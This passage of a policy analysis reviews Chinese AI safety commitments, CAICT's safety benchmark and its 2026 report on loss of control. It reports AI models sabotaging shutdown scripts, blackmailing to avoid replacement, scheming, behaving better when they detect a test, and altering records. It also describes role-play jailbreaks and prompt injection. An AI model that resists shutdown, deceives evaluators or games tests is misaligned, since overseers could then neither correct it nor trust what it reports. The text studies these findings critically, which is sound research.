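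The Shanghai AI Laboratory went further, publishing a framework with Concordia AI for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. Its red lines and early-warning indicators cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, AI that copies itself, strategic deception and AI research without human control. CAICT's revision lacks this kind of detail, although the laboratory helped launch both documents during the same conference. CAICT could therefore have briefly mentioned loss of control without introducing an idea new to its partners.

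The documents probably differ partly because they had different audiences. The laboratory's framework is for developers of general-purpose models, while CAICT wanted pledges that phone makers, security companies and telecoms operators could also sign. A promise not to let a customer-service system help criminals makes sense for nearly all of these companies, but few would have the staff to test whether a model might copy itself to another computer. Some signatories do build advanced agents, however, and the old clause was useful for them despite its vagueness.

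The Commitments Framework directs companies' attention to misuse of their models, but not to whether the models stay under control. For example, a company preparing an agent that can write code and operate a computer might test for misuse by checking whether the agent helps a criminal break into a bank. To assess control, it would also test whether the agent stops when an operator tells it to and whether it tries to get around limits on its access, since an agent that refuses every criminal request could still fail these tests.

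CAICT was promoting a different version of the commitments, but the change does not clearly release any company from its earlier promise. The companies that signed in 2024 had promised to assess agents for uncontrollable elements, and nothing in the revised text indicates that they withdrew that promise. CAICT described the Commitments Framework as building on the 2024 text and did not announce that it had withdrawn that text. In January 2026, it was still counting signatories to the AI Safety Commitments and describing disclosures under the original six headings.

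### The dispute over DeepSeek

In October 2025, AI Frontiers wrote that some key companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments". A reader called the article highly misleading and said the supposed second round was only a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed.

CAICT and other members of CnAISDA launched the Commitments Framework, which does not list signatory companies. On this evidence, DeepSeek was no more absent from it than Alibaba or Tencent. CAICT said that it would work with the "signing companies" (签署企业) to put the text into practice. The phrase most naturally refers to the companies on AIIA's 2024 list, which includes DeepSeek.

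The confusion may have come from the five new companies that appeared on the disclosure website at about the same time, which were joining the 2024 commitments. There was therefore no reason to expect a new signature from DeepSeek, and its absence does not show that DeepSeek had withdrawn or refused to take part.

The new text consists of seven promises, which its sponsors call a code of conduct. It has no tasks, deadlines or schedule for signing, so "work plan" is not an accurate description either. Most of the promises apply to companies that had not signed the text. CAICT may have intended to ask for signatures later, but did not say so at the launch.

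The reader also asserted that DeepSeek was among the companies that disclosed their practices in July 2025. CAICT's January 2026 report gives the number of companies but not their names, so the claim can't be checked against it. Separately from AIIA's disclosures, DeepSeek published safety test results for its R1 and V3 models in *Nature* in September 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025).

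## Safety tests of Chinese models, 2024 to 2026

CAICT and AIIA collect companies' accounts of their safety work and also test models themselves. Their AI Safety Benchmark has run since April 2024, and most of its questions concern illegal content, leaked information and social ethics. The main exception is a July 2025 test of coding models, in which CAICT rated 11 of the 15 models medium or high risk after finding that they often helped people write attack code. CAICT also added a "frontier" dimension to the benchmark that year, but its main reports give little detail on what this dimension tests.

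### Questions, attacks and scores

CAICT has tested AI products since 2018, though its early tests mostly measured the products' usefulness. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, by March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. It developed the AI Safety Benchmark with AIIA's safety governance committee, and the benchmark became the safety part of Fangsheng (方升), CAICT's general platform for evaluating AI.

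The benchmark is a large bank of test questions in Chinese, some of which include images or video. By December 2024, CAICT had collected more than 500,000 test inputs in three areas:

- "red lines", meaning politically sensitive and illegal content;
- leaks of personal or company information;
- social ethics, which includes discrimination, insults, public morality and users' mental health.

In the name of the benchmark's first area, "red line" means a kind of content that a model should not produce, whereas in debates about frontier risk the term usually means a danger that should stop a model's development or release.

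Testers can ask a model a question directly or combine it with an attack, such as a role-play jailbreak. For example, they might first ask how to steal a company's customer records, then ask the model to play a film character who explains the theft. CAICT added attack methods to the benchmark's categories in August 2024. By December it had more than 80 templates for prompt attacks and dozens of attacks that combine images and text.

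The number of prompts in the bank is a poor guide to the range of risks it covers, because testers can reuse a question with many templates. A thousand questions and 80 templates would produce 80,000 prompts without covering any new danger.

In the first round, in early 2024, CAICT put 7,343 questions in 12 categories to eight language models. Seven were Chinese, including models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Baichuan, SenseTime and 360, and the eighth was Meta's Llama 2. CAICT gave each model two scores:

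- The Responsibility Score is the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately.
- The Safety Score also counts refusals as successes.

A model that answers 70 of 100 questions well, refuses 20 and answers 10 badly gets a Responsibility Score of 70 percent and a Safety Score of 90 percent. A model that refused everything would get a perfect Safety Score but a Responsibility Score of zero, so it helps to have both scores.

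Like a risk baseline built on refusal rates, both scores do not show how serious a failure is. An insult and working instructions for a poison would each count as one bad answer.

### Rights, power and dangerous chemicals

The first round did include some questions that sound closer to frontier risk, in categories such as "anti-human tendencies" and "dangerous chemicals". The benchmark's ethics area also had a heading for "AI consciousness", which covered anti-human inclinations and "appeals for rights" (权利诉求).

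Translators disagree about the last phrase. *Abandoned?*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, translates it as "Appeal for power". The Chinese words for "rights" (权利) and "power" (权力) sound the same, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that CAICT's graphic contained other typing errors of this kind. If CAICT meant "power", the test would concern power-seeking, which many researchers see as a route to loss of control. But Chinese legal scholars use the phrase for AI systems that ask people for rights, so "rights" is more likely.

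In a mid-2024 report on Fangsheng, CAICT compared AI's hidden safety risks to a sword of Damocles and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's concern that AI might take over from humanity. This counts as "reported", the first step on the four-step scale.

The answers to these questions are weak evidence about whether a model can be controlled. The questions seem to test what a model writes about people and itself, but a model that writes politely about humanity might still get around its restrictions to finish a task. A hostile answer might only be an imitation of science fiction. CAICT may just have wanted to stop chatbots from alarming users.

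*Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives no examples of the chemical questions, so it is also unclear whether they concerned weapons. The category could include anything from mixing household cleaners to making a nerve agent. Specialists would need to write and grade a real test on chemical weapons.

### A larger benchmark

When Ding checked three Chinese safety benchmarks in mid-2025, CAICT was publishing new results for its benchmark every quarter. SuperCLUE-Safety had not been updated since January 2024, and Flames had not been updated since December 2023.

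| Round | Models | Main subject | What CAICT published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Eight language models | Twelve categories, from privacy to "anti-human tendencies" | Names of the models, with anonymous scores |
| Late 2024 | Nine multimodal models and seven language models | Resistance to attacks | Scores not linked to companies |
| Early 2025 | Large models | Hallucination | Results on hallucination only |
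| July 2025 | 15 open-source coding models | Faulty code and help with cyberattacks | Number of models at each risk grade, with mostly anonymous results |
| June and July 2026 | Models and products that companies enter | Five categories, including coding models and smartphones | Certificates and results promised |

The late 2024 round included multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. One of the attacks was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read.

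Ding saw the hallucination round as a sign that the benchmark was shrinking. He had missed the tests of coding models, and later corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The programme had moved from one broad test to a series of narrower ones.

Hallucination remains a serious problem in these tests. In January 2026, CAICT reported hallucination rates above 10 percent for language models and above 30 percent for multimodal ones. All 15 models in one set of results exceeded 10 percent, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, though the rates varied widely. CAICT does not explain in the January report how hard the questions were, so a rate of 10 percent doesn't mean that one in ten everyday answers is false.

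By then the benchmark had roughly doubled in size, to more than a million test items, and covered over 30 types of risk and more than 20 methods of attack. Its three main areas were still red lines, data security and social ethics. CAICT credits more than 30 organisations with launching the benchmark.

### Version 2.0 and the "frontier" dimension

In 2025, CAICT reorganised the benchmark into five dimensions: content (内容), protection (防护), application (应用), scenario (场景) and frontier (前沿). The January 2026 report includes a diagram of this version 2.0, but the accompanying text only names the dimensions.

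Some of the names are fairly easy to interpret. "Content" probably covers the original questions, and "protection" probably covers a model's resistance to attacks. "Application" and "scenario" suggest tests of finished products and of particular uses, such as finance or medicine. "Frontier" could mean the most dangerous abilities of advanced models, or just new kinds of product.

CAICT's research report on AI safety of 24 November 2025 is the best clue to what the benchmark's frontier dimension covers. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, the report uses "frontier risks" for two problems within models: "alignment resistance", which presumably means that a model resists attempts to change its behaviour, and the development of self-awareness. If the benchmark uses "frontier" in the same way, this dimension concerns control more than weapons.

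Self-awareness would be very hard to test. CAICT gives the example of AI agents that talked to each other in a non-human language. This does not help much, because computers constantly exchange data that people cannot read, and doing so requires no awareness. A test of behaviour, such as whether an agent obeys an instruction to stop, would be more useful.

In its January 2026 report, CAICT gives no result from the frontier dimension. It describes the benchmark as a test of "content safety" that helps companies stay within compliance limits. It discusses tests of dangerous capabilities separately, and its examples include Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, an American organisation that evaluates models. This suggests CAICT still saw the benchmark mainly as a content test after the change to version 2.0.

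Other evaluators have been more explicit than CAICT, whose text on its own frontier dimension does not make clear which harms it covers. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a proposed framework with 94 risk dimensions, has a separate category for catastrophic and existential risks. The category's value depends on the questions in it, but it at least shows developers which harms the evaluators have in mind.

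### The coding tests of July 2025

The coding tests are the benchmark's most direct work on a frontier risk. AI Safety in China reported in early 2024 that AIIA was looking into the security of coding models. In July 2025, CAICT tested 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek.

CAICT built the test set from code in real open-source projects. It used this code to create risky examples, then applied attack methods to turn them into malicious instructions. The set has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 attack methods. If the items were spread evenly, each combination of language, function and attack would have about nine, which is enough to show broad weaknesses but not to measure how a model handles each combination.

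CAICT tested models on writing programs from descriptions (text-to-code), rewriting existing programs (code-to-code), and explaining what programs do (code-to-text). It looked for malfunctions, such as faulty or invented code, and misuse, such as writing malware.

CAICT gave one model its best grade, "controllable" risk. It rated three models low risk, nine medium and two high, and the group as a whole medium. "Controllable" here means the lowest level of risk and does not refer specifically to loss of control.

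AI Safety in China reports these results from CAICT's full publication in November:

- Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts at text-to-code tasks.
- In the same tasks, 9.5 percent of outputs could cause real harm without any changes.
- Models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used advanced prompt attacks.
- Models resisted malicious rewriting of code 53.7 percent of the time.

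Code-to-text tasks also produced errors, but CAICT considered them less open to misuse.

A "high risk" grade therefore seems to mean that a model did badly across tests of faulty code and malicious requests, not that CAICT found it able to carry out a major cyberattack. Neither AI Safety in China nor ChinAI gives the score cutoffs between grades or mentions any consequence for a high-risk model, such as a delay or extra safeguards.

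The figure for non-experts is worrying, but it would be more informative with a comparison. Attack code ranges from a simple script anyone can find with a search engine to a program that exploits an unknown flaw in a power station. A stronger experiment would give the same tasks to non-experts with and without the model and count how many more attacks succeed with it. OpenAI's argument about o1 and biological weapons relied on a similar difference between the information a model contains and what it enables a person to do.

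Refusal rates may also overstate how safe open-source models are, since users can train the refusals away. Ideally, CAICT would test what these models refuse both in their original version and after someone has tried to remove the refusals.

PACEbench, a test by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners, is closer to a real attack. A model has to find its targets among several computers, combine different weaknesses and get past working defences. In 2025, seven advanced models managed some simple tasks, but none got past the defences. The two tests measure different things, since a model may be willing to write malicious code but unable to run a whole attack. This gap between willingness and ability matters less as models become better at working alone.

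Even so, the coding tests are an important change. CAICT's December 2024 reports had barely mentioned the danger of large cyberattacks. CAICT later warned in its own name that coding models could enable autonomous cyberattacks on a wide scale, and it supported the warning with tests of malicious code. On a fairly generous reading, this puts the risk of large cyberattacks at the third step on the scale, "matched". The risk does not reach the fourth step because CAICT did not say at what grade a company should stop developing or releasing a model.

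### Other findings from November 2025

CAICT's November report also covers weaknesses in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new type of content security risk. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss such material, even if the user can read the reasoning.

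ChinAI's account does not define the sensitive categories. If they follow the rest of the benchmark, much of the 6 percent may be politically sensitive rather than related to weapons or crime. The finding still shows why developers need to check a model's reasoning as well as its answers, since the reasoning could also contain dangerous instructions.

CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced 200 percent more harmful content, or three times as much, when testers tried to induce it. ChinAI's summary does not give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1 to 3 percent or from 20 to 60 percent, which would call for different responses.

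Researchers at Peking University found another weakness. A short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason without stopping, and so could random characters. An attacker could use this to waste a company's computing power. The company could still end the process, so this is a reliability fault rather than loss of control in the narrow sense.

CAICT also proposed a way to rank risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology:

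| Priority | Type of risk |
|---|---|
| High | Severe and likely harms that current systems already cause |
| Medium | Less severe but likely harms from mature technology, such as data leaks by chatbots in some industries |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence |
| Low | Risks from products at an early stage, or with limited reach |

Loss of control is in the third group because CAICT considers it very severe but unlikely in the near term. In December 2024, CAICT mostly repeated other people's warnings. CAICT itself now names the risk, which is a stronger statement and puts it on the second step, "listed". It also recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

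There is a reasonable case for this order, since companies have limited staff and data leaks are already harming people. But the method is weak for irreversible harms whose safeguards take years to develop, because it may be too late to start work once such a risk becomes likely. The ranking also depends on forecasts that can go out of date quickly. In July 2026, Concordia AI updated its platform for monitoring frontier risks and reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold.

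The November report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to AI Safety in China. The newsletter called this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the danger. The omission is also a step back from CAICT's two December 2024 reports, which both listed weapons misuse. CAICT may have left the subject out because the report covered its own tests, none of which were on weapons, but there is no direct evidence of the reason.

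CAICT wrote that Chinese and foreign tests use overlapping methods, but that foreign evaluators tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. This fits the benchmark's history, and the government's filing rules give developers a reason to want content tests.

### The 2026 evaluations

CAICT invited companies to enter its first batch of 2026 evaluations, with tests due in June and July. ChinAI describes five categories, which are different from the five dimensions of version 2.0:

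- the internal safety of AI, including coding models;
- AI platforms, including the trustworthiness of those that developers use to build large models;
- applications, including AI smartphones;
- the use of AI for security work, including automated tests with agents;
- AI infrastructure, including an assessment of the "autonomy rate" of AI coding.

The coding tests are the most clearly relevant to frontier risk, especially if CAICT uses the same methods as in 2025 and publishes comparable grades. Those grades would show whether newer models are better at refusing malicious requests. The meaning of the "autonomy rate" is less clear. It might be the share of programming that an AI system can do without human help, which would help in judging how much damage an agent could do. But it might instead measure independence from foreign technology, which is what "autonomous" often means in Chinese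 industrial policy.

The tests of agents are also ambiguous, because they might measure how many flaws an agent finds in a company's software or whether it stays within the network it has permission to examine. When CAICT began evaluating agents in April 2024, it mainly looked at how well they planned, used tools and served their users.

CAICT promised to issue certificates and publish the results. ChinAI covered the announcement before the tests began, and it is unclear whether CAICT has since released the results.

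### Anonymous scores, voluntary entry and the role of developers

CAICT usually publishes scores without linking them to particular companies. This can make companies more willing to take part, since a bad result won't immediately drive away customers. It also avoids showing criminals which models are easiest to misuse. Early tests may also be unreliable, which would make a public ranking unfair. MLCommons also keeps scores anonymous in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a demonstration test in Chinese, because the test is still under development.

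That last reason becomes weaker as a programme gets older, and CAICT's benchmark was in its third year by mid-2026. Because the results are anonymous, a hospital or bank can't use them to choose a safer model. Outsiders can't check whether a company with a bad score has improved, or use the scores to judge how well a company has kept its pledge to test its models.

In the July 2025 results, only four of the 15 models were rated controllable or low risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high risk. DeepSeek's two models could have received any of the grades.

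CAICT could disclose more while still protecting companies. It could give a developer the results privately, allow a few months for repairs, and then publish the model's name and grade. Security researchers often handle software flaws similarly. Users may keep old copies of open-source models, so some dangers would remain after repairs, and CAICT might still need to withhold the details of attacks that work.

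Voluntary entry has a similar trade-off. CAICT has no power to demand access to private models, and cooperation may give testers more information than they could get from the public version. Companies also have a commercial reason to enter, because they can show a good score to potential customers. Experts interviewed for *Chinese AISI Counterparts* considered this an important motive.

A company that expects a bad score can stay out of the tests or enter only its safest product, so the average result may make the market look safer than it is. A certificate could help sell a model without showing how it compares with those that never entered. This problem is smaller for open-source models, which CAICT can download and test without waiting for companies to enter them. CAICT could extend the benchmark to every major open-source release, including those from companies such as Moonshot that did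 not sign the AI Safety Commitments in 2024.

The closest ties are between the testers and the developers. AIIA brings together many of the companies whose models CAICT tests, and Ant Group, which signed the 2024 pledges, helped CAICT test a model from DeepSeek, another signatory. CAICT has also worked with Alibaba on a separate test, *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which uses short factual questions about safety. Nine of the paper's 12 authors worked at Alibaba and two at CAICT.

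Developers can contribute a lot to such work because they know how their models fail, follow new attacks and have the computing power to run large tests. Tan and colleagues argue that a model's safety depends closely on what it knows about subjects such as law, policy and ethics. A company that serves millions of users is also likely to know which mistakes matter in practice. In its January 2026 report, CAICT complained that the industry lacked a system for leading and smaller companies to build tests together. It also found that results from different institutions were hard to compare because the institutions had not agreed on methods, data or measures.

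If companies influence the choice of questions or see them in advance, they could train a model to pass without making it safer in other situations. Developers might also prefer tests of privacy and illegal content, for which they already have filters, over tests that could delay a profitable release. CAICT itself reported in 2023 that developers were gaming other benchmarks.

The coding results are some evidence against the worst version of this concern, that the benchmark exists only to advertise member companies. All three developers had signed the AI Safety Commitments, yet CAICT rated most of their models medium or high risk. Outsiders still have to trust CAICT's account of the grades. CAICT could make the grades easier to trust by keeping some questions secret from all developers, disclosing which companies helped write the others, and letting an independent laboratory repeat part of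 the test.

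## Loss of control in CAICT's January 2026 report

In January 2026, CAICT published its AI Safety Governance Research Report (2025), which goes further on loss of control than its 2024 reports did. The report warns in CAICT's own name that AI could get out of control, cites experiments in which models resisted shutdown, and advises developers to set criteria for frontier risk. But it does not suggest any criteria, and it offers OpenAI's framework as an example while describing an outdated version. Most of the report concerns faults that discourage businesses from using AI. It discusses superhuman AI only in a closing passage about the distant future.

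### Two lines of work, three stages

CAICT wrote the report for industry, with help from Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, two telecoms operators, a bank and a coal research institute, among others. The report calls its plan "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵). The horizontals are management and technical work, and the verticals are the stages of developing a model, deploying it in a system, and using that system. CAICT wants companies to do both kinds of work at every stage because it thinks they can no longer rely on patching faults one by one.

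| Stage | Management | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Criteria for acceptable risk, an impact assessment when a project starts, a new risk assessment after major changes | Data cleaning, alignment training, red-teaming, tests for hallucination |
| Deployment | Local installation in sensitive fields such as finance and medicine, testing before launch, regular updates | Secure cloud systems, code audits, filters on what goes in and out |
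| Use | Risk tools built into daily work, filing with the regulator, labels on AI content | Access controls, watermarks, identity checks, monitoring |

This suits an industry in which different companies handle different stages. A hospital that adapts an open-source model can't inspect the training data, but it can test the model before launch and restrict which records the model reads. Such a user can add only filters and extra reference material, and CAICT concedes that these do not effectively prevent faults inside the model. Protection against loss of control therefore depends heavily on the original developer.

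CAICT also wants companies to work together on benchmarks, disclosure and fault reporting. It is building an AI vulnerability database that takes reports from security companies and independent hackers. In the same passage, it says that members of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of American developers, have worked out a process for disclosing dangerous capabilities as well as vulnerabilities, but it mentions only vulnerabilities for its own database.

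The chapters on finance, medicine, transport, energy and telecoms show what CAICT means by industrial risk. A bank's chatbot might give an improper answer, a medical assistant might make up advice, and a model that schedules work in a coal mine might issue a wrong instruction and set off a chain of accidents. For the mine, CAICT describes a double check in which the model must explain its decision, and the decision must then pass a separate set of safety rules. This is a good safeguard, partly because it doesn't depend on the model judging its own decision correctly.

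### Have governments moved on from broad risks?

CAICT justifies this focus by saying that attention in 2025 moved from broad (宏观) risks to the specific ones that hold back industry, and that governments and companies put more weight on realising the technology's value. It calls unsolved safety problems a serious obstacle to AI's benefits. The problems it names there are data security, bias, hallucination, emotional dependence and polluted data.

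Some of the report's evidence comes from names. France called its February 2025 meeting an "action" summit, while earlier hosts had called theirs "safety" summits, and Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. CAICT interprets the British change as a turn from broad risks to practical applications. The new name is weak evidence of that, because an institute can change its name and keep running the same tests.

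Others have noticed a similar change in emphasis. Fudan University's *全球人工智能治理趋势* (2026) (Trends in Global AI Governance), written for that year's World AI Conference, describes safety as a minimum requirement that countries must still meet, while capacity-building, industrial use and access to the technology become more prominent. AI Frontiers judged in October 2025 that frontier safety came second to development and economic growth in both China's domestic policy and its diplomacy.

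But CAICT's own survey of foreign policy contains evidence against the claim. Diplomats may have talked less about catastrophe in 2025, but some lawmakers were writing rules specifically for frontier models. The survey covers a California law on frontier AI transparency and a New York law of December 2025 that, in CAICT's words, draws safety red lines for the most advanced models. It also reports that scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao called in July 2025 for red lines on AI behaviour.

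### Control as a present problem

The report raises loss of control early, among the new features of AI risk. CAICT argues that the limits of a large model's abilities are unknown and keep changing. The resulting dangers include mistaken decisions by the model, failed value alignment (价值对齐失效) and "even technology out of control" (甚至是技术失控). CAICT calls these problems systemic and concludes that fixed defences no longer work against them.

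In November 2025, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-low priority linked to artificial general intelligence. In January 2026, it discussed the evidence on loss of control in a chapter on the industry's current challenges.

That chapter returns to emergence, the appearance of abilities that nobody trained into a model. CAICT writes that theory cannot predict which abilities will appear and that training cannot precisely limit them. The 2023 blue report made a similar argument with a poor example, a chatbot that threatened a user. This time, CAICT follows the argument with experiments in which models disabled a shutdown script or tried to prevent their own replacement. CAICT doesn't define "out of control", but these examples fit the narrow sense, in which people try to stop a system and fail.

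CAICT recommends that developers test their models for deceptive behaviour. This advice raises loss of control to "matched", the third step on the four-step scale, because a model hiding what it is doing is one of the main ways people could lose control of it.

CAICT gives weapons less attention in this report than it did in 2024, when it called their misuse a threat to all humanity. The report mentions biological and chemical weapons, alongside job losses, as examples of events whose probability is hard to calculate.

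### Resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the shutdown experiment. According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, the researchers gave each model a series of basic maths problems. After the third problem, a message warned that the machine would shut down when the model asked for the next one. The instructions included "please allow yourself to be shut down".

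CAICT correctly reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. Codex-mini did so in 12 and o4-mini in one, while the Claude, Gemini and Grok models always complied. CAICT therefore exaggerates when it writes that the three OpenAI models bypassed the shutdown in "a large number" of tests.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, also reports a second experiment that CAICT leaves out. When Palisade removed the instruction to allow shutdown, o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, Codex-mini in 30, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3. The instruction thus prevented about nine-tenths of o3's sabotage, which is encouraging, but an operator needs a shutdown command to work every time.

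The smaller figure is still the better evidence about control, because a model that removes an obstacle to finishing its task despite the instruction has acted against a clear order. A model that does so without the instruction has arguably misunderstood what people want. Neither figure shows that o3 wanted to survive, since training that rewards finished tasks might produce the same behaviour.

### Blackmail by Claude Opus 4

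The most striking figure in CAICT's report is that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 turned to blackmail to prevent its shutdown 84 percent of the time. The report's footnote cites a trade news site. CAICT also relied on a news site for its mistaken claim about o1 in 2024, but this time the figure is correct.

In the model's system card, Anthropic reports asking Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace Claude and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Anthropic also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails stated that the replacement was more capable and shared Claude's values, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs. The rate was higher when the replacement appeared to have different values.

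CAICT doesn't mention how narrow this test was. Anthropic had designed it so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. When Claude had other choices, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The figure shows that the model could make a very harmful choice in an extreme situation, but not how often it would do so in actual use.

CAICT also calls the behaviour "strategic deception", which isn't quite right, because a blackmailer has to make the threat openly. Anthropic noted that such episodes consistently involved overt reasoning and actions that people could follow.

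The system card has better evidence of deception. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates when this helped it reach a goal, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version. Anthropic thought this happened mainly because the early version followed harmful instructions too readily. It believed the final model behaved roughly like models already in use, but it did not have results from the same tests on the final model.

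CAICT adds, without citing a source, that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 tended to conceal their aims in some extreme situations and even tried to evade testing. Apollo's findings on the early version of Opus 4 give some support to the claim about that model, but Anthropic found no evidence of coherent hidden goals in the version it released.

### Models that behave differently under test

CAICT describes a Chinese experiment straight after its remarks about Claude. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Fudan University, studied whether models behave more safely when they recognise a test. The team gave models harmful requests and varied how much the prompt revealed about the evaluation. A second model then read the first one's reasoning for signs that it had recognised the test.

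One set of tests combined 313 forbidden requests with a role-play attack. DeepSeek V3 answered safely 55 percent of the time when the prompt did not mention an evaluation, and every time when the prompt described the evaluation in full. For DeepSeek R1, the rate rose from 1 to 34 percent. Models below a certain size showed almost no such effect. Giving a system a basic memory of earlier exchanges made it 2.3 times as likely to recognise the evaluation, and its safety score was 19 percent higher.

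However, recognising a test did not always lead to safer behaviour. When R1 had records of recent tests in its memory, it recognised the evaluation in its reasoning in 92 percent of cases but answered safely in only 7 percent.

CAICT reports the main finding correctly but writes that models "deliberately" (有意) behave better in tests and revert in real use. Fan and colleagues avoided the word "strategic" in their definition because the change may be a by-product of training, for example on text about students who guess what an examiner wants. They also compared behavior across different test prompts, so their results don't measure how the models behave with real customers.

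DeepSeek or Alibaba released 15 of the 17 models in this set of tests. CAICT names American models in its examples of shutdown resistance, blackmail and evasion, but gives only the size of the models in the Fudan study. Its readers could easily conclude that only foreign models have these problems, though many of those readers probably use DeepSeek or Alibaba models.

### What later results add

The experiments date from 2025, and the blackmail figure was already out of date when CAICT published it. *Teaching Claude why*, a May 2026 update from Anthropic, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in the company's evaluation of such behaviour.

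This improvement is hard to interpret because of the problem the Fudan team studied. In a passage from Haiku 4.5's system card quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said it would not publish full results for scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and false accusations. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust that it would behave the same way in a real emergency.

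Anthropic has since looked for failures in a wider range of simulated workplaces. It found agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting on their behalf. These failures are less dramatic than blackmail but closer to the work companies give to agents.

The update also supports CAICT's alignment advice to teach a model to understand why something is unsafe as well as the surface rules. In Anthropic's experiments, training on examples of good behaviour in situations close to the test reduced bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent, but adding the reasons behind the good choices reduced it to 3 percent.

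But CAICT also recommends further training on a small, carefully made set of safe questions and answers. Anthropic came to believe that Claude 4 models failed as agents largely because it had relied on chat data with no examples of tool use. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions may still misbehave when it controls a company's email account, so Chinese developers of agents would probably need more than CAICT's question-and-answer set.

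### Criteria for frontier risk

In its advice on development, CAICT asks companies to set "red lines and bottom lines" for a model's purpose and its compliance with rules on personal information, content, security and intellectual property. It also asks them to set risk criteria (风险准则) for frontier risk. These criteria determine how much risk a company will accept and how it develops its business.

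This is more direct than the 2024 plan, in which CAICT told companies to choose an acceptable level for risks in general. Frontier risk now has its own criteria, set during development. But CAICT still leaves the level to each company, and it doesn't propose a way to measure the risk or a consequence for exceeding the level. A developer could therefore follow the advice by writing only that it accepts "moderate" risk.

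CAICT uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as its example. The report names and links to version 2, but its description fits the first version, which OpenAI introduced in late 2023.

| | CAICT's description | First version | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk areas | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | The same four | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
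| Levels | Four | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Rule for release | Medium or below | Medium or below after safeguards | High-capability models need safeguards first |

The Decoder listed the same four areas and four levels when it covered the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Its later article, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, describes the updated version. OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, so the list of areas alone should have alerted CAICT to the change.

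The mistake matters because the old rule sounds stricter. Someone who trusted CAICT's summary would think OpenAI broke its own policy by releasing ChatGPT Agent with a "high" rating for biological risk, although version 2 allows such a release with enough safeguards. Elsewhere in the report, CAICT praises ChatGPT Agent for pausing if the user leaves while it is working in an email or bank account.

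CAICT mentions OpenAI's rule for deployment but omits the limit OpenAI had also set on further development. Its 2024 plan had a similar gap.

An accurate account of version 2 would have been a less convenient example for loss of control. OpenAI moved long-range autonomy, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards into "research categories", because it was still working out how these harms might happen and how to test for them. Among control problems, version 2 sets firm thresholds mainly for AI self-improvement. A Chinese developer that copied it would still have to set its own limit on how much a model may resist shutdown.

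CAICT's advice therefore stays on the third step. It points companies towards the fourth by recommending that each choose a threshold, but it doesn't set one. A firmer rule might come from the sector standard on managing AI system risk that CAICT is leading. CAICT says the standard will specify requirements for organisation, procedures and risk control, but does not mention frontier criteria.

### What comes soon and what comes later

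CAICT ends with its expectations for the short and medium term, which concern four areas:

- tracing the source of AI-generated content;
- making decisions easier to explain in medicine, finance, courts and self-driving cars;
- managing AI through a regular cycle of planning, checking and correction;
- developing safety tests for particular industries.

None of these is specifically about control. Better explanations could help people notice that a model is pursuing the wrong goal, but CAICT mainly wants them so that patients and customers can understand decisions that affect them. The industry tests could check how an agent responds to a stop command, though CAICT doesn't suggest this.

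The report then discusses the "distant future" (远期未来), when AI may go beyond being a tool and become an actor that adapts and develops its own strategies. Such AI might surpass human intelligence or become self-aware, and CAICT considers it very uncertain whether it would act in line with humanity's core interests. The report recommends research into safety by design, more flexible governance and international cooperation, but gives no dates and assigns no tasks to companies.

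This is in tension with the earlier chapter, where CAICT says that frontier models already show resistance to shutdown and that research on superintelligence is moving from theory into early practice. CAICT may think this behaviour is only a warning sign for now and would become dangerous in much more capable systems. That view is defensible, but it is also a reason to put the preparation on the near-term list.

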